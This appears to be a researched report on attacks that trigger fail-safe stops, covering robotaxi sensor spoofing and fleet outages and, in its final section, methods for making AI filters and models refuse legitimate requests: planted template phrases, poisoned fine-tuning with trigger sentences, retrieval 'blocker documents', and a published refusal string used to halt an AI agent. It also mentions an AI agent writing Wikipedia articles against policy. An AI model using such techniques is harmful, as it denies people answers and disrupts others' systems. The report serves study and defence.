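A false lidar obstacle doesn't always make a car brake, even if the sensor registers it. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, lists among the conditions for braking that lidar must dominate when the software combines sensor data. A car that gives more weight to its cameras might drive on. But designers can't always give the cameras priority, because lidar may be the only sensor that detects a dark object at night.

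### False obstacles from mirrors

Random pulse timing does not protect against an attack that uses the car's own pulses. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) placed mirrors at the roadside that reflected some of the pulses onto another surface, such as the side of the car, and back. Lidar software calculates positions as if light travels in a straight line, so it recorded a nonexistent object behind the mirror. The materials cost about $60.

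The team tested the mirrors on a Kia Soul driven by Autoware at 8 km/h. Whenever the attack succeeded, the car stopped, sometimes abruptly in the middle of a turn and sometimes well before the turn. Autoware classed the reflection from a large mirror as a vehicle, with up to 74 percent confidence. It couldn't identify the reflection from a smaller mirror, but still treated it as an obstacle. Avoiding unidentified objects is sensible, because a car shouldn't need to know what something is before avoiding it, but it also means an attacker doesn't need a very convincing imitation.

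In simulation, a following car hit the stopped car in all three reported configurations. The collisions are less informative than the stops because they depended on the simulated follower's reaction time. The road test was also limited to low speed, one car and one type of lidar. At ordinary city speeds, the reflection might appear too briefly to stop the car, or it might cause more dangerous braking.

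In November 2026, Bouferroum and colleagues found that the mirrors still made Autoware stop in every simulated attack drive when it ran without their defence, a software filter that recognises reflections by their geometry and brightness. With the filter, no car stopped for the original attack. On real recordings, the filter removed about 96 percent of the false vehicle's points and almost none of the real ones. Three of the five researchers also worked on the original attack, so this is not an independent replication, and they tested the effect on driving only in simulation. The results do suggest that manufacturers could reduce the problem without replacing the sensors.

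### Projected people and hidden stop signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two commercial products that use cameras: a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a device that warns drivers of hazards. When they showed a stop sign for a fraction of a second in an advertisement on a digital billboard, the Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road. It also braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road. The Mobileye device gave false alerts but had no control over the car.

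Nassi and colleagues think this resulted from a "better safe than sorry" policy at Tesla rather than an ordinary software bug. Under that policy, the car reacts to something the camera sees even if its other sensors detect nothing. In the mirror attack, by contrast, Autoware reacted to a lidar obstacle that no camera would have shown. If a car stops whenever any one of its sensors detects a danger, an attacker can stop it by fooling whichever sensor is easiest to fool.

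The researchers also trained a filter to recognise these images from the camera feed alone, using cues such as light, surface and context. In tests, it caught 99.4 percent of them with no false alarms. The researchers told both companies about the problem, but neither responded to a request for comment, according to WIRED's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*.

These results show that commercial software could make this mistake in 2020, but not that robotaxis or today's Teslas, after six years of changes, would do the same. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so someone in the driver's seat can press the accelerator after a false stop. A robotaxi has nobody to do that, but its lidar might show that the projected pedestrian has no depth. Lidar is less useful against a picture of a stop sign, because a real sign is flat too. A detailed map of real signs could help,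 unless the car has to obey temporary ones.

Commercial systems also differ from one another. The security news site Security Boulevard summarises 2025 research in which some attacks on commercial sign recognition always worked against a particular function, but not in general. One reason was that the systems remember signs they have already seen. This presumably makes a real sign harder to hide, since the attacker has to hide it before the car detects it. But it could make a false sign more effective, because the car might remember it after it has disappeared.

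*PHANTOM* (2025) describes a newer kind of picture, distorted so that it looks like a real object only from a certain viewpoint. In a driving simulator, such pictures fooled several object detectors in varied weather and light. They worked only within a few metres, which at 50 miles per hour left 0.18 seconds to react. That is too short for a car to stop, so it would drive over the picture while braking. At higher speeds, such pictures seem more useful for causing a rear-end collision than for keeping a car stopped.

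### Learned planners and models that follow language

Wan and colleagues studied planners with hand-written rules, the industry standard in 2022. Newer systems increasingly learn to drive from data. A learned planner may have no fixed 0.4-metre margin to exploit, but it could still learn to stop too readily if its training rewards caution, and engineers would have no line of code to inspect and correct.

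Attackers can also mislead software about where other vehicles are going. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) shows that a fixed pattern on another vehicle can make a self-driving car misjudge that vehicle's position, with the error growing as the viewing angle changes. In one case, a vehicle that was about to turn right appeared to drift left, and the self-driving car gave up overtaking it. In another, the car braked hard. The abandoned overtake resembles the lane change that Apollo abandoned because of a car behind it, but the fault here is in perception rather than in a planning threshold.

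Some experimental driving models also take in language, which gives attackers another way to influence them. *ReasonBreak* (2026) examines how corrupted text affects Alpamayo, a model that reasons in words before choosing a path. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) uses hostile instructions to drive dangerously, by hurrying through junctions or ignoring obstacles. It makes sense to test these first, since a car that obeys them could kill someone. But a model that ignores these instructions won't necessarily ignore a false warning. A model trained for safety may be more likely to obey a request to stop, because it looks like a request to be careful. This is a conjecture about cars, though researchers have found related weaknesses in robots that run on language models.

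### Would a commercial robotaxi make the same mistakes?

Apollo is the closest link between these experiments and a commercial fleet, because its developer, Baidu, also runs robotaxis. But the public code may differ from the code in Baidu's cars, and a small change to a margin or a sensor could remove a flaw. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a fleet has one of these flaws.

Apollo and Autoware have similar margin flaws even though their code is quite different, so other companies could easily have made the same mistake. But a robotaxi that works in a city every day will often meet bins on both sides of a narrow lane, and its engineers would soon notice if it got stuck each time. Commercial fleets have therefore probably fixed the most common versions of this problem, though flaws that need a rarer arrangement of objects may remain.

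The video of the Waymo stuck near traffic cones provides some evidence from a real robotaxi. Wan and colleagues suspect that the planner was at fault rather than the sensors, because the display inside the car showed its surroundings correctly. They could not be certain because Waymo gave no official explanation.

Commercial fleets also have remote assistance, which the test cars did not. A stop that is permanent in a simulation might last only a few minutes in a robotaxi if a staff member can see that the road is clear. This should help with boxes beside the lane and with mirrors, if the company lets its staff overrule the lidar. Remote assistance can't prevent a sudden stop from causing a collision, because the braking is over before anyone can respond. The boxes would also remain beside the lane, where they could stop the next car.

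Someone who only wants to stop one robotaxi can stand in front of it, which is far easier than building a laser device. Boxes and mirrors are more useful to an attacker who wants to be elsewhere when the car stops, or to leave obstacles in several parts of a city. Companies can check for at least some of these weaknesses with little effort. An author who knew the planning code prepared it for PlanFuzz in less than an hour, and an operator's own engineers have the source code and recorded drives that the tool requires.

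## What happens when a whole fleet stops at once?

A cone, a cardboard box or a man in the road stops one car. Many of a single company's robotaxis stopped on the same evening in San Francisco in December 2025, and the same thing happened in Wuhan in March 2026. As far as anyone knows, nobody caused either stoppage on purpose, but both show what an attacker could gain by interfering with something that all the cars depend on.

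### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and waits at the junction for an answer. Waymo introduced these checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post it published three days after the fire.

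The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a January filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) wrote that the cars had no notable trouble with the signals during the first hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo recalled some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the answers came more slowly. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began parking the cars or calling them back to its depots.

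Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They had 1,593 of the CPUC's "stoppage events" lasting two minutes or more, an average of almost two per car. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA)'s summary of a March 2026 city hearing.

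The 1,593 stops are an imperfect measure of the queue for remote help. Waymo points out that they include cars caught in ordinary traffic and that not all happened at dark signals. At the hearing, it declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, which would have been more informative. It had also been reluctant to release the number of stops. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a CPUC conference on 9 January at which the company largely repeated its earlier statement. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a judge reprimanded Waymo for claiming the figure was a trade secret. Waymo released it three weeks later.

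*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymos blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building.

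Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that afternoon and evening. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. At the hearing, Waymo blamed the hotline delays on the same surge in requests that had left its cars standing. The delays made it harder for the city to get the cars moved, and Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive himself.

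SFMTA concedes that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the robotaxis are hard to separate from those of the blackout, but the records do complicate Waymo's timeline. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, had to move a Waymo out of the way, though that car may have stopped for some other reason. The city also received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which prevents new trips but doesn't move cars that are already stuck.

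Outside experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's later account fits Koopman's view better, because cars that had lost contact could not have flooded its staff with requests. Some cars may still have lost their connection.

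Waymo has since begun alerting its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. At the hearing, it described better training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and would not say when it would increase capacity.

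Reducing the number of requests seems the most useful of these changes, because it works however many assistants are on duty. But it also means that cars must cross more dark junctions without human confirmation, which is what the checks were meant to avoid. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can usually manage this, although some of those crossings may have followed a confirmation. The new alert also covers only dark signals, and in November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after its cars blocked intersections on flooded streets (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

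### How the queue for help grows

Suppose 40 assistants each handle two requests a minute, for a total of 80, while 100 new requests arrive every minute. The backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a car joining the queue will wait 7.5 minutes (600 divided by 80).

The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests then fall to 60 a minute, the assistants reduce the backlog by only 20 a minute and need another half hour to clear it. If harder questions raise the time per answer from 30 seconds to 45, the team clears only about 53 requests a minute, and at 100 requests a minute the backlog reaches 600 in about 13 minutes.

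This simple version exaggerates the queue's growth, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. If each moving car in a fleet of 1,000 asks for help once every ten minutes, the fleet starts by sending 100 requests a minute. Once 200 cars are waiting, the other 800 send only 80 a minute, which the assistants can handle. The queue then stops growing, with a fifth of the fleet standing at junctions and a wait of 2.5 minutes.

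An attacker could cause this without stopping every car, by creating more requests than the staff have time to handle. This takes fewer extra requests when the staff are already busy. In the example, a team that normally receives 70 requests a minute falls behind if it receives another 11 a minute. Doing this with cones or boxes would be difficult because it would take a new stop every five or six seconds. A blackout does it far more easily because it affects hundreds of junctions.

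### Cars that block other cars

The queue example considers each car in isolation. In the pictures from San Francisco, some robotaxis were blocking others, and Smith argues that staff may have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam. That is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case.

A robotaxi waiting for an answer at a dark signal can leave a second one stuck behind it in the previous junction. If an assistant answers the second car first, that car still can't move, and it may have to ask again if the answer is out of date by the time it can. The assistant has spent time without freeing either car, and the second still blocks the cross street, where there may be more robotaxis. Smith suspects that handling the queue poorly in this way can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He was speculating about Waymo, but a quarter of the city's 42 reports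 mentioned more than one driverless car.

Blocked streets also slow the crews that have to retrieve cars in person. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic, crowds and road closures trapped about a dozen Waymos near the Golden Gate Bridge. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that some stood still so long that their batteries ran out. A remote assistant can't move a car with a flat battery, and tow trucks had to remove some of the cars.

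### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, has its largest fleet in Wuhan. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, people there began telling the police that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes cars stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. In a video cited in The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic police officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out into the traffic.

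*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of a ring road. Customer service did not answer his calls, and after about half an hour a recorded message in the car blamed a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency system responded. His trip, normally about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. The police reported no injuries, although Wang mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

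Lu's car was evidently able to drive, and it had somewhere to go, so stopping in the lane did not meet the minimum standard that Smith proposes for a minimal risk condition. If the other cars were in the same state, a better fallback could have moved many of them out of traffic even without fixing the original fault.

After a preliminary investigation, the police blamed a "system failure", which does not identify what failed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central systems than suffered a fault in their driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days after the stoppage, states as fact that the cars lost their connection to the company's remote computers and that this made them stop on the spot, but it names no source. The explanation fits the message Lu heard, but neither Baidu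 nor the government had published details of the cause by late July.

Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, so the reported stoppage involved perhaps a tenth of them. Some of the others were presumably parked or charging. The rest may have kept running because they used a different server, mobile network or software version, and knowing which would help Baidu and its rivals limit the next failure.

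The regulatory response to the Baidu outage affected other companies too. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report from 29 April, says that China had stopped issuing new licences for level 4 vehicles. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Three government agencies had also told cities to review their robotaxi operations, and the authorities had suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan.

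Bloomberg based its report of the permit freeze on unnamed sources. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the ministries did not respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. In July, a second Bloomberg report, published in The Star as *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), said that permits were gradually resuming after an industry-wide review ended in late June. It also relied on unnamed sources but gave a concrete example, a permit for Momenta to run trials in Shenzhen. The freeze therefore probably happened, although neither report cites an official announcement.

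From early July, Wuhan residents posted pictures of Apollo Go cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers. At about the same time, the Chinese commentary described most of the fleet as still parked under covers. It also reports that a draft mandatory national standard, completed on 16 June, requires cars to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance with their own systems. OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), an AI-generated summary, links the stoppage to a proposed road safety law that would set duties for makers of autonomous vehicles.

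### Choosing which roads to block

An attacker who can't interfere with a shared system could still try to disrupt a fleet from the street by stopping cars in the places that matter most. *A game-theoretic analysis of DoS attacks on driverless vehicles* (Shah and Nagaraja, 2019) models this as a game between an attacker and driverless delivery vehicles on a city's road network. The attacker places a limited number of units on chosen roads, and any vehicle that meets one stops and loses ten minutes. The attacker's goal is to make as many deliveries late as possible, while the vehicles' goal is to finish their deliveries on time. Both sides can change their strategy after each round of the game.

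The attacker knows the map and the traffic but not the delivery schedules. The simplest of the nine attack strategies picks roads at random. Another picks roads with high "betweenness", meaning they lie on a large share of the shortest routes between places in the city. Several others pick the few roads that connect otherwise separate districts, as bridges often do.

The vehicles normally take the shortest route. One defence has them avoid the most important roads. Another, called Mixnet routing, comes from research on anonymous communication. In this method, each vehicle gives every road a random score and takes the route with the lowest total. The attacker can't predict that route because every vehicle uses different scores, but the route is still much more direct than wandering at random.

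Shah and Nagaraja had records of real courier deliveries for London and Beijing. For eight other cities, they combined real road maps with artificial schedules based on the London data. The paper's introduction mentions twelve road networks, but its results cover ten.

In London, when vehicles took the shortest routes, 30 attack units on high-betweenness roads, which many shortest routes share, made about 70 percent of deliveries late. Mixnet routing reduced this to zero. But Mixnet relies on the roads that connect districts, and the attacker could respond by targeting them. In London this led to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. In seven of the other cities, no single pair of strategies was stable.

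As few as eight units could cause significant disruption in Beijing, where the average delivery window was half an hour, compared with 2.2 hours in London. Chicago held up better because its street grid offers many similar routes, but the worst attack on shortest-route driving still made about 60 percent of deliveries late. In many cities, 10 to 30 units could delay 20 to 50 percent of deliveries even with Mixnet. Avoiding attacks also took time. A London round took about 11 hours without an attack, but the longest took about 24 hours when vehicles avoided important roads under the betweenness attack.

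The paper presents its results as the best case for the fleet because it leaves out congestion, which would make more deliveries late. In San Francisco, stopped cars did hold up the traffic behind them. The ten-minute delay may also be too short if a crew has to come and tow the vehicle.

But other assumptions help the attacker. The vehicles don't share the locations where they have been stopped, whereas a company running its own fleet would see the stops on a map and reroute the remaining vehicles. The police also never remove an attack unit. A vehicle has 2.2 hours to make a delivery in London, so a single ten-minute stop would seldom make the delivery late. Many of the delays must therefore come from vehicles stopping repeatedly during a long round, which an operator would surely notice.

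The percentages are a poor forecast for a robotaxi fleet because the London records date from 2007 and cover parcels, for which a random detour matters much less than it would to taxi passengers. It is easier to believe the more general finding that vehicles are easier to disrupt when they all concentrate on the same roads instead of spreading out.

### What the cars have in common

Shah and Nagaraja's attacker needs a separate unit at every road they target. In San Francisco and Wuhan, many cars stopped without anyone going near them, because they relied on shared resources that could fail or run short, including remote staff. A team large enough for a normal day can be far too small when hundreds of cars need help with the same problem.

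The average number of stopped cars is misleading when a whole fleet can stop at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars is stopped 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. About ten will be stopped at any moment, and hardly ever more than 20. Now suppose a shared fault stops all 1,000 cars together for 1 percent of the time. The average is still ten, but usually no cars are stopped and occasionally all of them are. A recovery team sized for ten cars would cope with the first fleet, but not with all 1,000 cars stopping at once.

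The cars in a fleet also all depend on the mobile network. Smith pointed out that a complete loss of wireless service during the San Francisco blackout would have made remote help impossible, however many assistants were available. He did not know whether Waymo's cars could switch between networks. Switching would help if one network failed, but perhaps not if a power cut disabled several. It also wouldn't help if the fault was in the company's own cloud service, as it may have been in Wuhan, because every network would connect the cars to the same broken system.

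Cars running identical software respond to the same situation in the same way. At a dark traffic light, some human drivers will go while others hesitate, but if a company's software is too cautious about dark signals, every car that meets one may hesitate. Software that isn't cautious enough also affects the whole fleet. Waymo recalled about 4,500 cars after 11 of its cars had entered closed freeway lanes since the start of October 2026, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Shared software also lets a company repair the whole fleet with one update, which is a large advantage over human drivers. But until that update arrives, an attacker who finds a reliable way to stop one car can expect it to work on the others.

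Robotaxis also share permission to operate, so a regulator can restrict many of them at once. California barred Waymo from its freeways that November, and the company then stopped using freeways throughout the United States. In China, the reported freeze on permits also applied to Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not stopped. Baidu's cars blocked roads in Wuhan for a few hours, but the service there was suspended for about three months. An attacker who wanted to hurt a robotaxi company might therefore do more damage through the regulator's response than through the stoppage itself.

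## How are content filters and AI refusals triggered to block legitimate use?

When a chatbot classifies a request as dangerous, it declines to answer or stops partway. This refusal is a language model's fail-safe stop, and text triggers it. To stop a robotaxi, an attacker has to get near it or tamper with something it depends on, but text can reach a model through a web page, shared document or software package that the attacker posted weeks earlier.

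### How a guardrail reads a request

Developers train models to refuse certain requests. A refusal can also come from a guardrail, a filter that checks a model's input and output. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, a report for the security company JFrog, explains that a guardrail cuts off the response and replaces it with a refusal instead of making the model reconsider. This can happen even when the model is halfway through a useful answer.

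The simplest guardrails apply handwritten rules, such as a list of banned words. Classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard score a conversation against a list of harms and block it if the score is too high. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer type, in which a language model writes out an analysis before giving a verdict. Developers use this type to check AI agents, programs in which a model browses the web, writes code or runs other software with little supervision.

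All of these filters make mistakes, and a stricter threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, during testing, refused to say where the television series *Sex and the City* takes place, even though nobody had attacked the model. The question had triggered a filter for sexually explicit content.

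An attacker can cause such mistakes on purpose because a model receives everything as one run of text: the developer's instructions, then perhaps the user's question, then any web page or file that the software has fetched. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to respect the marks, but neither method is reliable. A guardrail that gives one verdict on the whole input can refuse an innocent question about a web page because of something on the page. Robots that run on language models are similarly vulnerable to spoken alerts.

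### Getting harmless requests blocked

Most research on attacking guardrails concerns jailbreaks, in which someone words a harmful request so that the filter lets it through. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024, revised April 2025), Zhang, Xiong and Mao studied whether an attacker could instead make a filter block someone else's harmless requests.

A content filter can be modeled as a function *f* that returns 1 for a request it blocks and 0 for one it lets through. Each request combines the user's text, *u*, with a template, *t*, the standard wording that the user's software adds every time. For a harmless *u*, the filter should return *f*(*u* + *t*) = 0. An attacker who wants it to return 1 for every harmless *u* can try changing the template or corrupting the filter.

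To change the template, the attacker has to get a short phrase into a file on the victim's computer. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploiting a flaw in the victim's software or posing as a helpful supplier of templates. To find the phrase, their program starts with an openly harmful request and repeatedly alters it, looking for a short, innocuous-looking version that still triggers the filter. This is easiest when the attacker can inspect the filter's parameters, the numbers that determine what it flags. Meta publishes Llama Guard's parameters, so anyone can inspect them. If the parameters are secret, the attacker can only send requests and observe the responses.

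Attackers can also poison a model during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts it to a particular job, by adding examples in which the model refuses harmless questions. In one variant, the model learns to refuse only requests that contain a certain innocent-looking sentence, so it behaves normally until the attacker inserts that sentence into the victim's template. The researchers needed only 10 or 20 examples.

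They tested both routes on harmless prompts, including general questions, programming, mathematics and logic. The table shows the highest share of these prompts that each method blocked.

| Model | Planted phrase, parameters known | Planted phrase, parameters secret | Poisoned training | Poisoned training with a trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99% | 87% | not reported | not reported |
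| GPT-3.5 | not possible | 53% | 57% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | not possible | 16% | 2% | 13% |

A phrase of about 30 characters, using only English words, still caused Llama Guard 3 to block over 97 percent of the prompts. The filter was also about 20 percentage points easier to trigger than the original Llama Guard, which suggests that its developers had not been testing for such attacks. An ordinary false-positive rate would not have revealed the problem because it counts only accidental blocks.

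GPT-4o was much less affected, and phrases developed on Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7 percent of its prompts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to better reasoning, and suggest that meaningless fragments have less effect on models that think step by step. That explanation is doubtful, since GPT-4o normally starts answering straight away. It may be better at recognising that a garbled phrase isn't a request. Planted phrases also worked less well on long prompts, where they made up a smaller part of the text.

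The team tried two defences from research on jailbreaks. One makes random changes to a request before checking it, and the other adds protective wording to counteract the attacker's. Both reduced the attack's success but made the filter much less accurate. It then caught fewer than 30 percent of unsafe prompts and blocked more than 10 percent of safe ones, even when nobody was attacking.

The weakest part of the scenario is the access it requires, because a person who can edit files on someone's computer could simply break the software. Zhang and colleagues reply that a refusal is stealthier than a crash. This is fair, since the victim will probably blame the AI company first. But a user whose requests are all refused will look for the cause fairly soon, and deleting the phrase from the template solves the problem.

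### Documents that make an assistant refuse

Many AI assistants search a collection of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The software converts the question and every document into lists of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It gives the model the few documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. If outsiders can add to the collection, as they can on Wikipedia or a review site, an attacker with no access to the user's computer or the model can add a document that the model may read.

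Shafran and colleagues call a document that makes such an assistant refuse a "blocker document". They suggest that a business owner might use one to stop an assistant from summarising bad reviews, someone with a criminal record to suppress answers about it, and an employee to hide customer complaints. A refusal is harder to catch than a false answer because it contains nothing to fact-check, and people are used to assistants saying they don't know.

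The researchers took 100 questions from each of two standard datasets, one built on 2.6 million Wikipedia documents and the other on 8.8 million web documents. For each question, they added one document to the collection. Their program had no access to the assistant's internal workings, but it could submit the question repeatedly, alter the document each time, and keep the changes that moved the answer closer to a refusal.

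With six small and medium-sized open models, the finished documents blocked between 28 and 73 percent of the questions the assistant had previously answered. Some refusals cited safety and others cited insufficient information, and both count as fail-safe halts. The model usually also had four genuine documents, so a single bad one often overrode them.

These documents were largely gibberish, and software that measures how unnatural a text is could easily detect them. Rewording the question cut the success rate to 16 percent or less. A document that blocked one model rarely blocked another, and on larger commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate never exceeded 13 percent.

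Defences against planted instructions gave mixed results. SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer answers that ignore instructions hidden in documents, held the blocker documents' success rate to 20 percent or less. StruQ trains a model to follow only instructions that appear in their proper place. It made the blocker documents more effective in eight of nine comparisons, but in most cases it reduced the success of documents that simply ordered the model to refuse.

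Shafran and colleagues also report that "safer" models were easier to block. Llama-2-7B, which one benchmark rated the most trustworthy of the models they compared, was the most vulnerable. A plausible explanation is that a model that avoids anything possibly harmful will refuse more readily when a document hints at harm. The evidence is limited, though, because the comparison covered only three models and rankings from other safety benchmarks matched vulnerability less closely.

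Two years later, the attack in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) overcame several of these weaknesses. Its documents read like ordinary reference or legal text and don't tell the model to do anything. They present the subject of the question as sensitive or restricted, so that a refusal looks like the responsible choice. The attacker builds a stand-in assistant from any available model, tests documents on it, and adds the one that works to the real collection, so the real assistant never receives a suspicious series of test questions.

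This works because developers train their models to refuse much the same things, which Li and colleagues call "alignment homogeneity". Documents they had tested only on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, blocked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from answering 83 percent of questions from one dataset. Unlike the weaknesses shared within a robotaxi fleet, this one extends to competing companies' products.

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the stand-in and took 200 questions from each of three datasets, leaving out those the assistant couldn't answer even without an attack. GPT-5.2 failed to answer 76, 69 and 95 percent of the rest. For 82 percent of the questions in the first dataset, the planted document was among the five that reached the model. If it caused all the refusals, GPT-5.2 refused in about 93 percent of the cases where it read the document. Getting the document to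 the model was therefore harder than getting the model to refuse.

An older attack that inserted a blunt malicious instruction blocked 75 percent of the questions in that dataset on Llama-3-8B, but only 6 percent on GPT-5.2. Newer models seem to have become much better at ignoring instructions in documents, but they still have to rely on most of the information there for searching to be of much use.

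The same fact explains why most of the defences did little. A filter that looks for planted instructions had almost nothing to find. Asking a model to double-check whether the refusal was justified barely helped, because the document supplied a plausible justification. Rewording the question lowered the attack's success rate from 69 to 44 percent in one dataset but had almost no effect in the other two. A fake-news detector worked best in the first dataset, where it lowered the rate from 76 to 54 percent.

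Each document blocks only one question, so the attacker has to guess roughly what people will ask. The attack therefore suits someone who wants to suppress answers about a particular person or product much better than someone who wants to shut down an assistant. Li and colleagues tested it on fixed collections of documents, not on a live service. A large search engine ranks pages partly by reputation, which should make it harder for a new document from an unknown author to rank highly. A company's internal collection of customer feedback may have no such protection.

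### A test signal that anyone could send

For a time, an attacker could make Anthropic's Claude models refuse with a string of characters that Anthropic had published, without designing a document.

Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* offered a string that would trigger a refusal, so developers could test their apps without writing something harmful. Claude can send its answer piece by piece while separate classifiers check for violations of Anthropic's policies. If the classifiers stop the answer, the app receives a refusal code but no message for the user. An app that isn't built to handle this might show half a sentence and then hang. Antivirus companies have long provided a harmless test file for much the same reason.

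The string also worked outside tests. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where an attacker could leave it, including support tickets, wiki pages, error logs and group chats. Any program that passed text containing the string to Claude would stop. He describes this as a risk in how developers connect Claude to untrusted text, not a vulnerability in Claude itself. That seems generous to Anthropic. Developers could have filtered the string out, but Anthropic could have put the test signal in a separate part of the request that a web page cannot reach.

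The stop could also last long after the first refusal. A language model doesn't retain messages between requests, so an app usually sends the conversation so far with each new message. Once the string was in the stored history, every later request contained it and triggered another refusal. Anthropic told developers to remove the refused part or clear the history before continuing.

The blogger Aphyr added the string to every page of his blog to keep Claude off the site, hoping to reduce the large amount of AI-generated spam he was getting. When he asked Claude about one of his pages, the chat stopped with a notice that safety filters had flagged it. He expected the change to take several days to have its full effect, because Claude often reads a stored copy of a page. When a reader complained that publicising the trick would help people get around it, Aphyr suggested asking Anthropic to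 remove the string from its documentation. It isn't clear that his spam decreased. The string could only deter spammers who used Claude and whose software read his pages first.

In March 2026, somebody used the string against TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that ran on Claude and had been writing Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers recognised the writing as AI-generated on 6 March, and that the agent then confirmed that it was an AI. Wikipedia prohibits using AI to write new articles from scratch, and an administrator blocked the account. According to *The Interrogation* (2026), a post on the agent's own blog, an editor also put the string on the agent's talk page twice, with a comment announcing a test of "the claude killswitch".

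A later post on the same blog, *The Refusal String Attack*, describes what followed. The agent ran on a schedule, and each session that fetched the talk page ended without an error message, which looked like a timeout or a bug. The logs showed policy violations, which suggested the agent was misbehaving, so its operator removed its Wikipedia task. But the sessions kept failing because the string was already in the stored history. It took twelve hours to find the cause. The operator then cleared the history and changed the software to replace the string before the model could read it.

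These details come from a blog that an AI agent writes about itself, and press accounts don't entirely match it. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* calls the attempt to stop the agent a failure but also says it temporarily shut the agent down. Both descriptions could be right, since the agent was running again after the repair.

It is debatable whether this was an attack on legitimate use. The agent was breaking Wikipedia's rules, and the editors had good reason to want it gone. But the administrator's block affected only its editing on Wikipedia, while the string apparently disabled its scheduled sessions even after it no longer had the Wikipedia task. Someone could have used the same string against an agent entitled to read the page, and the editor who posted it could not control which other Claude programs encountered it.

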